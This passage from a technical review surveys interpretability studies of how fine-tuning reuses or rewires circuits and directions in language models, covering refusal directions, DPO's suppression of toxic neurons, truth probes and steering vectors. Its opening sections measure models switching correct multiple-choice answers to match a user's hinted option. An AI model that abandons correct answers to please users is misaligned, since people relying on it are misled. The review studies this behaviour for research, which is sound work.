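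They ranked heads by how many flips each one reversed when they patched in its output from the prompt without the hint. Patching the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the flips not used for the ranking in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2b, the smallest model in the circuit analysis, seven heads reversed 80% of the flips caused by a user's suggestion.

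To test whether the four types of hint depended on different heads within the same eight, the team chose heads using three types and tried them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the fourth type's flips in the two models tested.

Qwen-2.5-14B was an exception. Its eight best heads reversed only 44% of the flips, and its 16 best only 58%. The behaviour there involves more heads, so one small circuit doesn't serve all four types of hint in every model.

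The team also did not establish how the heads connect, so the evidence for a particular wiring is weaker than the evidence for a shared set of heads. They call a head a reader if it attends most to the letter of the hinted option, and a writer if patching it reverses many flips even though it attends mostly elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2b, patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only one when the writers' outputs were held fixed, which suggests a path from readers to writers. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and only three flips when the writers' outputs were held fixed, so the writers pass on the effects of other heads too.

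Base models already showed the behaviour. In plain text, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 75% of the questions that both it and its aligned version answered correctly without a hint, while the aligned version flipped on 58%. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell from 71% to 25% after alignment. Alignment lowered the rate significantly in four of six models. The rate rose only in OLMo-2-7B, from 33% to 43%, and that increase was no longer significant when the team scored generated answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

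The weight transfers support the same conclusion. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model built on Llama-3.1-8B, chose the hinted answer on 80% of the test prompts. Replacing the query and output weights in six readers and writers with the base model's changed this to 81%, and copying a whole attention layer gave much the same result. In the aligned Gemma-2-2b, the transfers lowered the rate from 100% to between 95% and 99%. So the relevant difference between base and aligned models does not lie in those weights.

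The most direct evidence that the base model already contains the mechanism comes from an experiment without training. In chat format, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely answered correctly or followed hints. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the share of hinted answers from 22% to 69%. Patching six reader and writer heads reversed 53% of the flips the dialogue caused, while patching random sets of six heads reversed at most 7%. Since the weights were still the base model's, fine-tuning can't have created the heads' role.

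The chat roles seem to matter more than the text of the dialogue. The team also wrote the same eight exchanges as plain questions and answers, and compared the two formats on 41 items that the model answered correctly in both when there was no hint. Adding the hint flipped the model's answer on 46% of these items in the dialogue format and on none in the plain format. The items come from only 11 questions, so the exact percentage means little.

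### What 200 examples switch on

A small amount of training has the same effect as the dialogue. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, these models chose the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found earlier in Meta's aligned version reversed 54% to 73% of the new models' flips.

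Training on 200 coding examples raised the rate almost as much, to between 81% and 91%. These examples can't have taught the model to agree with users. They more likely taught it to answer questions in chat format, and its existing response to hints came with that ability.

Some of these percentages overstate the effect. The test prompts were ones on which Meta's aligned model had flipped, so high rates are unsurprising. The briefly trained models also answered only about half of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the full SFT model. A hint more easily changes a model's answer when the model can't answer correctly without it. This problem is serious for the small model, Gemma-2-2b, which after 200 examples chose the hinted answer on 94% of its prompts but got only 29% right without the hint. However, on a separate set of questions chosen without regard to any model's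 answers, 200 examples raised the effect of hints to the level of the fully tuned model in both families.

### The effect of the final RL stage

Alignment may still change how strongly the heads affect the answer, even if it doesn't create them. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from before and after the final RL stage, so Gupta and colleagues could test that stage separately. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted option. This increase was larger at the RL checkpoint than at the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, by about 7 percentage points for mild hints in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where the RL stage changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model.

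They then swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader. This transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in Tulu-3-8B and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B. The results were similar whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. When they swapped queries, keys and values separately, the queries transferred the largest share. RL therefore seems to have changed mainly what the middle layers attend to.

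Tulu failed a test the team had set in advance, which required the middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Two random control sets moved about as much as the middle layers because they happened to include the layer that holds the main writer. That layer alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and together with the middle layers it moved 88% to 89%. The change probably starts in the middle layers and passes through the writer, but the team separated the two only after seeing the first results and tested the separation on the same questions. The team lists 13 preset criteria that its experiments did not meet.

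Swapping only the reader layers moved OLMo-2-7B about halfway towards the other checkpoint, but moved Tulu-3-8B in the wrong direction. RL increased the effect of hints in both models, but may have done so through different mechanisms.

The circuit matters much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open trivia questions, patching its heads reversed 15.6% of Gemma-2-2b's flips, while patching random sets of heads reversed 1.3% to 7.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set. Patching worked better when a user challenged a correct answer and the model withdrew it. It restored 75% of these answers in Gemma-2-2b, above the 50% the team had required, and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, below that requirement.

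One possible reason fine-tuning preserves these heads is that some of them select answer letters. Every model that answers multiple-choice questions needs such heads, whether or not the questions include hints. Gupta and colleagues note that the heads they found may overlap with letter-selecting heads identified by other researchers.

### New connections between old components

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that the earlier evidence for reuse came from unrepresentative conditions, in which either the base model could already do the task or the fine-tuning data were general. Developers often fine-tune a model because it does a particular task badly, so the team trained models directly on five kinds of mathematical problem that the base models did poorly on.

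Two of the three models were small, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the third was OPT-6.7B. Full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 92% on number sequences, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples.

To find the circuits, they used a variant of edge attribution patching that handles sharp nonlinearities better. Plain EAP measures the gradient at a single point. The variant averages it over m points on the path between the clean activation e and the corrupted one e′:

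$$S=\left|(e'-e)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}\mathcal{L}\right|$$

Here eₖ is the activation at point k and 𝓛 is the loss. With m = 5, the estimate can detect a head that barely responds to a small change but switches to another token halfway along the path.

The team kept the top 5% of connections at each of a series of checkpoints, then counted how many entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. They did the same for components. With Δsₜ as the number of changes at step t and S₀ as the size of the first circuit, the average rate of change over n steps is

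$$\Delta_S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\Delta s_t}{S_0}$$

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the added and removed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. The result was the same for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and in all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting components that were already in the old one.

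Higher overlap for components than for connections is hard to avoid, however, because a component leaves the circuit only when it loses its last connection. Suppose a circuit has the connections A→C, B→C and C→D, and fine-tuning replaces A→C with A→D. All four components remain, so their overlap is 1. But the two versions share only two of the four connections found in either, so the connection overlap is 0.5.

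The effect is stronger in a dense circuit. Pythia-1.4B has 408 components (attention heads and MLP layers) and about 80,000 possible connections, counting each pair once. Five percent of that is about 4,000 connections, or ten for every component. Fine-tuning could replace most of them and leave the list of components almost unchanged. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't by itself show that connections matter more to learning than components do.

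The rate also counts temporary changes. If ten of 100 connections lie near the cut-off and drop out and return at alternate checkpoints, the average rate is 10%, even if the first and last circuits are identical. A useful baseline would be the difference between two circuits found in the same model using different samples of problems. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on altered data, and the connections they found in the base and fine-tuned models were far more stable than those in a network with random weights. This shows that the circuits are not just noise, but it doesn't measure how much of the change during training exceeds the noise.

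Circuits are also hard to interpret when the model usually fails at the task. Even before fine-tuning, the circuits reproduced at least 77% of the model's performance on the main tasks, but a circuit can faithfully reproduce wrong answers as well as right ones. On addition and subtraction up to 300, the model gets 82% of the problems wrong before fine-tuning, so its circuit need not contain a weak version of the method that the fine-tuned model uses. Much of the rewiring may come from replacing a poor guess with a calculation.

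Some practical evidence suggests that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues found the five layers where connections changed most, then trained the model again with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the larger matrices were in five random layers. The difference was larger on sequences (92.2% and 81.7%) but small on multiplication and division (96.0% and 95.5%). Changes in a circuit can therefore help to locate useful layers, but measuring them requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand.

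### Why an old circuit can be a poor guide

Many methods instead locate a circuit in the model before training, then train only its components. *Navigating by Old Maps* tested this approach on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, adding a second dataset to the training objective to preserve existing abilities. The components were individual weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one attention head. In one experiment, the team compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on arithmetic: changing all the weights, only 800 components from the original circuit, or only 800 random components. Li and colleagues' freezing experiment lacked a random control of this kind.

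Training only the circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training randomly chosen components, so the benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights. When the team instead chose the components from a circuit found after full fine-tuning, results improved on both the new task and the old one. This fits the gains Wang and colleagues got from using the later circuit, and it suggests that the components that matter after training differ partly from those that mattered before.

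To measure how far a circuit had moved, the paper first estimated the causal effect I of each connection on the output. It then added up the changes between the weights before training, θ, and after it, θ′:

$$D=\sum_{i\to j}\left|I^{\theta}_{i\to j}-I^{\theta'}_{i\to j}\right|$$

This distance doesn't distinguish a circuit that moved from one that got stronger. If three connections have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and fine-tuning doubles them all, the distance is 0.7, even though the circuit has the same connections in the same proportions. If fine-tuning instead swaps the first two effects, the distance is 0.4. Rescaling each model's effects separately would fix this, but the paper describes its scaling as a correction for differences between tasks. Some of what it calls migration may therefore be the strengthening that Prakash and colleagues found.

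The attention results are also noisier than the MLP results. The paper compared circuits from two random samples of the same data at the same stage of training. On a task of continuing repeated patterns, the rank correlation between the two circuits was 0.66 for attention components and 0.85 for MLP components. The authors interpret a low correlation as a sign that the model has not fully learned the mechanism. It also means that a single estimate of the attention circuit is less reliable, which increases the measured distance between circuits even if nothing has changed. Attention circuits may actually change more than MLP circuits, but this measure probably exaggerates the difference.

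The paper uses the contrast to explain why locating components before training has looked successful elsewhere. It argues that methods for editing or removing knowledge mostly target facts, which depend more on MLP layers, so the old circuit still gives a fair indication of which components to train. The supporting experiment is weak. Training the located components to make the model forget hazardous biological knowledge left it answering 73.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for random components. For continuing repeated patterns, which depends mainly on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The difference is larger for knowledge, as the explanation predicts, but it is only two percentage points.

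*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) goes further. It argues that a base model has no mechanism for a completely new task, so a search for one returns components that have little to do with the eventual solution. Freezing all other components may then prevent the model from learning the task. Chen, Zhu and Wang also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so the later paper is not independent support for the earlier one's argument.

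Their alternative is to predict which components will matter. They first fine-tune the model for one pass over 1% of the data, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This produces a small change in the weights, Δθ, that indicates the direction of training. They then multiply it by a factor K to estimate where a full run would end. If E(θ) is the importance of a component before training and S is the gradient of that importance with respect to the weights, the predicted importance is

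$$E(\theta^{*})\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

Suppose a component has a single weight and an importance of 0.1. The gradient is 0.2 at the start and 0.4 at the estimated end, and the weight changes by 1. The average gradient times the weight change is 0.3, so the predicted importance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A component that seems minor before training may therefore be worth training. The prediction assumes that training continues roughly in its initial direction. Since no single value of K is correct, Chen and colleagues average the results over ten values. They report that this guides fine-tuning better than existing methods in Mistral-7B and also works in models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, though none of these models is small.

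### Does prior skill decide between reuse and rewiring?

The simplest explanation for these conflicting results is that fine-tuning reuses a circuit when the base model already has the skill, and rewires it when the model doesn't. The main studies fit this pattern, but they also differ in other ways that could explain their different results.

| Study | Base model's behaviour | Trained on the tested task? | What the study compares |
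|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 66% correct; guessing gives 14% | No | Heads and their roles |
| Gupta and colleagues | Flips on 25% to 75% of items in plain text | No | Heads and attention patterns |
| Wang and colleagues | 10% to 47% correct (Pythia-1.4B) | Yes | Components and connections |
| *Navigating by Old Maps* | Varies by task | Yes | Strength of connections |

The best direct evidence that prior skill matters comes from *Navigating by Old Maps*, which compared tasks the model had and had not mastered within one experimental design. Circuits for mastered tasks changed less, but still considerably. Fine-tuning replaced many of the important components for choosing the right pronoun for a name, where initial accuracy was above 85%, and the paper reports significant change even on tasks where accuracy started at 100%. It is unclear how much of the remaining change is strengthening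 or noise, because the measured distance between circuits includes both.

Whether a study counts components or connections can account for much of the disagreement over reuse and rewiring. Wang and colleagues report that components change much less than connections, so the components alone would suggest reuse. Prakash and colleagues did not count how many connections survived in Goat. If every pair of heads in a circuit were connected, the growth from 72 to 175 heads would give an overlap of 0.41 for heads but only 0.17 for connections, even if every old connection remained. One paper could then describe the fine-tuned model's circuit as an enlarged version of the old one, while another described it as mostly new. However, the groups of heads did keep their roles, which a count of connections would not show.

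The training data may matter as much as prior skill. Goat was trained on arithmetic and tested on boxes, and the 200 assistant examples contained no hints. In both cases, the circuit under study may have survived simply because the training examples didn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of problem, so every example could push the circuit towards a better solution. Jain and colleagues' letter counter shows that a model can reuse an old mechanism even when it trains directly on the tested task, but in that case the old mechanism could already perform nearly all of the task.

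The addition and subtraction problems can help separate these explanations in a small model. As the largest number rises from 100 to 500, Pythia-1.4B's initial accuracy falls from 47% to 10%, while the form of the problem stays the same. If prior skill determines whether fine-tuning reuses or rewires a circuit, connections should change more as the numbers get larger. Wang and colleagues report that the connections in the fine-tuned circuits become more concentrated as the numbers increase, but that doesn't show how many of them are new. Larger numbers are also harder to learn, with final accuracy falling from 97% to 64% under full fine-tuning, so a fair test would compare checkpoints with equal accuracy.

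A test that uses only one fine-tuned model would take less compute. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B already solves 47% of the problems with numbers up to 100. Researchers could find one circuit in the fine-tuned model from those problems and another from the problems it solves only after fine-tuning, then compare both with the base model's circuit. Because the weights, training data and measure would be the same for both sets, a higher overlap for the problems the model could already solve would be good evidence that prior skill determines whether fine-tuning reuses a circuit or rewires it.

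## Directions that exist before fine-tuning, and how fine-tuned models come to use them differently

A base model may already have a direction for harmful content or for the truth of a statement. Fine-tuning could then change behaviour without changing the direction, by altering what activates it or how later layers respond to it. Showing this requires evidence that the direction exists before fine-tuning and that its effect on the output differs afterwards. Many studies provide evidence for only one of these.

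### The refusal direction in models that do not refuse

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction behind refusals in each of 13 chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Base models don't refuse dangerous requests, so they also tested whether the direction exists before safety training. For four of the chat models, they ran both kinds of instruction through the corresponding base model and measured the cosine similarity between its last-token activations and the chat model's direction. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

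Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation. This is plausible, but the "refusal direction", named for its effect in the chat model, may have nothing to do with refusal in the base model. It separates harmful from harmless instructions, so in the base model it may simply represent harmful content, which helps predict how a text about a crime continues.

The comparison measures only whether this direction is active, so it also doesn't show how safety training connected the direction to refusals. Barez and colleagues warn that refusal may depend on more than one direction, in which case the origin of this one would explain only part of the behaviour.

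### Connecting an existing direction to an answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 7B to test whether fine-tuning makes this kind of connection. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Linear probes could recover the answer from the base model's activations, but the model's own answers were close to chance.

He measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text with a sensitivity score:

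$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. A negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

Laubrock fine-tuned the base model with LoRA on 20,000 general conversations. In some runs, he added about 2,000 questions on the authorship of news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table gives d′, averaged over three seeds.

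| Test texts | Conversations only | With random labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The failure on chat messages is the most informative result. In the base model, a probe trained on news also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round (d′ = −0.44), because the features typical of AI-written news were more common in the human chat messages than in the AI-written ones. If fine-tuning had connected the existing news representation to the answer, the fine-tuned model should rank individual messages much as the probe did. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the probe's was 0.68 after training with correct labels and 0.04 after training with random ones.

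Scores from a classifier that used only word counts from the same news articles correlated with the model's answers at 0.32, but the correlation fell to 0.06 once Laubrock controlled for the probe's score. So the answers followed something in the base model's representation that word counts did not capture. Probes also transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss in performance at the text positions, which suggests that fine-tuning changed little about how the model encodes the text.

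This is better evidence of reuse than a matching direction alone, because the training data differed only in the added questions. But it is a correlation across 300 messages, and it doesn't identify the direction the fine-tuned model uses to produce its answer. The model is also larger than those this report focuses on.

### How DPO avoids toxic vectors

Fine-tuning can also make a model use an existing direction less. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, which they trained with DPO to produce less toxic text. Their explanation relies on the way an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. With bias terms and normalisation left out, its output for an input x is

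$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i^\top x)$$

Each neuron i has a key vector k, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream. The nonlinear function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

To find the value vectors that promote toxic words, the team trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction, out of about 98,000 in the model. One of these raises the scores of words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

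DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors or their keys, which all kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But the neurons became less active on the same prompts because training had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them.

A small shift in the residual stream can be enough to nearly silence a toxic neuron. Suppose the neuron's key has length 1, the residual stream has length 50, and their dot product is 2. The neuron's coefficient m is then about 1.95. Moving the residual stream by 4, which is 8% of its length, in the direction opposite to the key changes the dot product to −2 and m to about −0.05, so the neuron almost stops writing its toxic vector. Many layers can contribute to this shift. If the neuron is in layer 20, each of the 19 earlier layers would need to add only about 0.2 in that direction.

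Lee and colleagues call this a bypass, and they showed that the unchanged vectors could still produce toxic text in the trained model. The change comes before the bypassed component, whose neurons receive an input that no longer activates them. In another kind of bypass, the component still computes its result, but later layers ignore it.

Every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its values before and after DPO, so the toxic vectors were not unusual in changing so little. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs of texts, and a longer run might change the vectors more.

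The experiment is also partly circular. The team used the same toxicity probe to generate the rejected texts for DPO and to select the toxic vectors. DPO therefore trained the model against text that strongly expressed the probe's direction, which makes a drop in the activity of similar vectors more likely. Preference data from people might produce a different change.

The drop in these neurons' activity doesn't show how much of the improvement it causes. The shift in the residual stream also reaches the output, where it could lower the scores of toxic words directly. Holding the toxic neurons in the base model at their activity levels from the DPO model would separate the two effects.

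### Which positions in the prompt carry the change

Researchers can find where a readout changes by exchanging activations between checkpoints at selected prompt positions. Laubrock did this with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In all six of his base models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, a probe at the last token perfectly separated true from false negated statements. The models' own answers were often much worse. In OLMo 2 7B, the d′ of the model's answers rose from 0.80 before SFT to 3.36 after it. In Apertus 1.5 8B, it rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed.

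Another probe was trained on simple statements without "not" and then applied to negated ones. In both base models, it ranked the negated statements the wrong way round. The direction it had learned seems to represent whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. After SFT, a probe trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. A "truth direction" found with one kind of statement can therefore represent something narrower than truth.

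Since the information was available before SFT, the simplest explanation is that training left the representation of the statement alone and changed how later positions used it. Laubrock ran the base model and replaced its residual stream after one layer with that of the SFT model, either at the tokens of the statement or at the tokens after it. These exchanges support the explanation for Apertus but not for OLMo 2. The table shows how much of the improvement in OLMo 2 each exchange transferred.

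| Tokens replaced | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Everything after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

When the base model received only the SFT model's layer 12 representation of the statement, it gave mostly correct answers. Its later layers could already use that representation, so SFT must have changed how the model encodes a negated statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change in encoding can't be explained only by the model having already processed the question. In Apertus, replacing the statement's representation transferred at most 23% of the improvement, but replacing the representations of the tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10.

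The probe for negated statements could not have detected this difference between the models. It already separated the statements perfectly in both base models, so its accuracy could not rise when the encoding changed.

For authorship, OLMo 2 fit the simpler account, in which fine-tuning changes the readout but not the encoding. Swapping activations between checkpoints at the tokens of the textbook summaries transferred none of the change at any layer, while swapping them at the tokens after the summaries transferred it from about layer 12. In Apertus, swapping at the text tokens transferred part of the change in the lower layers. Fine-tuning can therefore change the same model's encoding for one task and its readout for another.

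These experiments show where the difference between two checkpoints is at a given layer, but not where the model computes it. By layer 16, attention has already moved information from a statement to the tokens after it. Replacing the activations at those later tokens therefore also transfers the effects of any change at the statement's tokens in earlier layers.

### A later layer in instruction-tuned models

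Fine-tuning might also change the depth at which a model uses information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared models' answers with what linear probes could recover, using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Half were like "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one who leaves, and half were like "John told Mary to leave", in which Mary is.

Probes were more accurate overall than the models' answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, instruction tuning lowered the average accuracy of the model's answers from 59% to 51%, close to guessing, while the best probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 83%. The gap was largest for the instruction-tuned model on questions about "promised" sentences, where the model got 25% right and a probe got 90%.

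Much of that gap seems to come from a change in which person the model tends to choose. On the question-answering task, the base model got 71% of the "promised" sentences right but only 38% of the "told" sentences, so it chose the first person named about two thirds of the time. The instruction-tuned model got 25% and 58% right, so it chose the second person named about two thirds of the time. Neither model distinguished the two types of sentence well. The instruction-tuned model's low score on the "promised" sentences therefore reflects a reversed tendency more than a lost ability to use the grammar.

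Lu and colleagues then patched activations from one sentence into another at the two names and the final verb. They compared how often patches from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed a wrong answer with how often patches from sentences it had answered incorrectly did so. The table shows the layer where the two rates differed most for questions about "promised" sentences.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Difference in corrected answers |
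|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 24 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 37 points |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 19 points |

In both instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers after the layer where the probe did best. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning delays the point at which the model can use the information. The ten-layer figure is uncertain. For "promised" sentences alone, the best probe in the small tuned model was at layer 19, which reduces the gap to seven layers. Directly comparing the patching results in the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B gives a shift of six to eight layers.

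The search for the best patching layer also started at the probe's best layer, so it could not have found an earlier one. This matters most for the base models, where the effect was largest near the start of the search. The study has no base version of the 14-billion-parameter model, so only Qwen3-0.6B can be compared before and after tuning. Results from this one comparison, with 24 "promised" sentences, suggest a delay but are not enough to show that instruction tuning generally causes one.

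The team also tried to steer the small instruction-tuned model with the direction the probe had found. At every strength they tested, steering corrected none of the 18 wrong answers and reversed none of the 14 right ones. They infer that the direction a probe finds is not the one the model uses for its output.

Another result suggests a more specific explanation. When the team tested probes on main verbs missing from the probes' training data, accuracy on "promised" sentences fell by at least 30 percentage points in all six of the smaller models, but the probe in Qwen3-14B lost little accuracy. The probes in the small models had apparently learned to recognise verbs such as "promised" rather than to identify who was going to leave. Adding a direction that identifies the verb may have no effect when the verb is still in the sentence. These results also don't show that instruction tuning disconnected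 the direction, because the team reports this test only for the tuned model.

Other small models changed differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, instruction tuning left the model's accuracy at 71%, while the best probe's score fell from 96% to 75%. If that drop is real, tuning made the information itself harder to recover.

### Instructions that need more than one layer

Steering experiments usually add one vector at one layer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this can underestimate a representation. The paper examines how the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2 1B and 7B represent an instruction, such as to give the opposite of an adjective.

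They ran a model on the instruction followed by a query and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. In another run, they replaced the instruction with a single filler token and patched the saved activations into its position. If the model then gave the right answer, the patched activations must have carried the instruction. They scored each run by the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth.

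Patching two layers together often helped more than the sum of the improvements from patching each layer alone. This was true of every version of the model, including the base model, so fine-tuning did not create the effect.

Reciprocal rank can exaggerate such combined effects. If each patch alone moves the right answer from rank 100 to rank 10, each adds 0.09 to the score. If both together move it to rank 1, they add 0.99, even if their effects on the answer's logit only add up. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found combined effects in the logits themselves, so the choice of score can't fully explain them.

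The design suggests a fairly simple cause, because the query tokens read from the instruction's position at many layers. If the team patches only layer 7, the query has already passed through the earlier layers without the instruction. If they patch only layer 3, the later activations at that position will be wrong because the full instruction is missing. Patching both layers gives the query useful information at both depths. A model might use the same direction each time but need to read it more than once.

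This is evidence against the view that one direction at one layer carries the whole instruction. The instruction may still have a linear representation, since a linear probe could tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning seemed to change which layers worked best together. On the task of giving opposites, the best sets of three layers in the 1-billion-parameter model mostly included layers 0 and 1 before fine-tuning, but layers 14 or 15 afterwards. This resembles the later patching peak in Qwen3-0.6B, although the two experiments measure different things.

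### What a transferred steering vector can show

Adding the same vector to a base model and its fine-tuned copy tests whether the later layers of both respond to it in the same way. In 2025, Ward and colleagues reported that a direction they found in an 8-billion-parameter base model made a reasoning-tuned version backtrack, which means abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another. It did not have this effect on the base model.

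This is good evidence that reasoning training changed the response to an existing direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represented backtracking in the base model. The direction could have represented uncertainty, for example, and training could then have made the model reconsider whenever it was uncertain. Every possible result of such a transfer has at least one alternative explanation.

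| Base model responds | Fine-tuned model responds | Likely interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both models can use the direction | Neither uses it on ordinary text |
| No | Yes | Fine-tuning gave the direction a new effect | The base model rarely shows the behaviour under any intervention |
| Yes | No | Fine-tuning bypassed the direction | The fine-tuned model uses it at another layer or needs a stronger push |
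| No | No | Neither model uses the direction | The layer, position or strength was wrong |

A positive control would help interpret every "No" in the table. If another vector or prompt can make the base model backtrack, the base model's failure to respond to the transferred direction becomes much more informative.

Comparing the strength of the response across models also requires a common scale. Laubrock measured how much a model's preference between two answers, expressed in natural log-odds, normally varied among texts of the same kind. The standard deviation was between 0.21 and 0.53 in the base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 in the fine-tuned ones. A shift of 0.5 would therefore be large for some base models and small for some fine-tuned models. Comparing a vector's effect with that of random vectors in the same model avoids mistaking more extreme answers for a stronger connection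 to the direction.

The position at which the vector is added also matters. Laubrock also steered OLMo 2 at the last token, using each checkpoint's own direction separating true from false negated statements. This shifted the SFT model's preference by 1.07 and the base model's by only 0.09. But the SFT model's answer is largely determined by the last token, and its truth direction there was almost identical to the direction along which its answers varied, so steering may only make one of the answer words more likely. Adding the vector earlier, at the statement itself, would better test whether the model uses its representation of truth.

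Transfers in opposite directions can also give very different results. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the fine-tuned model's representation of a negated statement into the base model transferred at most 19% of the improvement. Copying the base model's representation into the fine-tuned model at layer 11 removed almost all of the improvement, lowering d′ from 3.42 to 0.09. The base model seldom used the two answer words, which makes its scores less reliable. If the result holds, the new representation was necessary for the improvement but far from sufficient.

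## Directions that narrow fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on a single subject can act much like a steering vector. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model's activations may shift in one fixed direction, even on text unrelated to baking. This shift is easy to detect, but it is harder to tell whether training created the direction or only made more use of one the base model already had.

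### Why a constant shift lowers the loss

Suppose a weight matrix W receives an input xᵢ on training example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i x_i^\top\approx-\eta\,\bar g\,\bar x^\top,\qquad \Delta W\,x\approx-\eta\,(\bar x^\top x)\,\bar g$$

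The approximation keeps only the average gradient and the average input, because the parts that differ between examples partly cancel. Under this approximation, the output for any new input x shifts along the average gradient. Activations are not centred on zero, so most inputs have a similar component along the average input, and their outputs shift by a similar amount.

Suppose two training examples have inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) and gradients (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With η = 0.1, the exact update multiplies the first input coordinate by 0.3 and the second by −0.1. This shifts the two outputs by (0.9, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.1), which lowers the loss on each example by about 1.0. The part common to both shifts, (0.9, 0), accounts for 0.9 of that decrease. An unrelated text with input (3, 0) also gets a shift of (0.9, 0), and no training example penalises this.

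Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found shifts of this kind in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one task, they trained a LoRA adapter on one layer so that the model always chose the riskier of two options. They then compared the vectors that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1.

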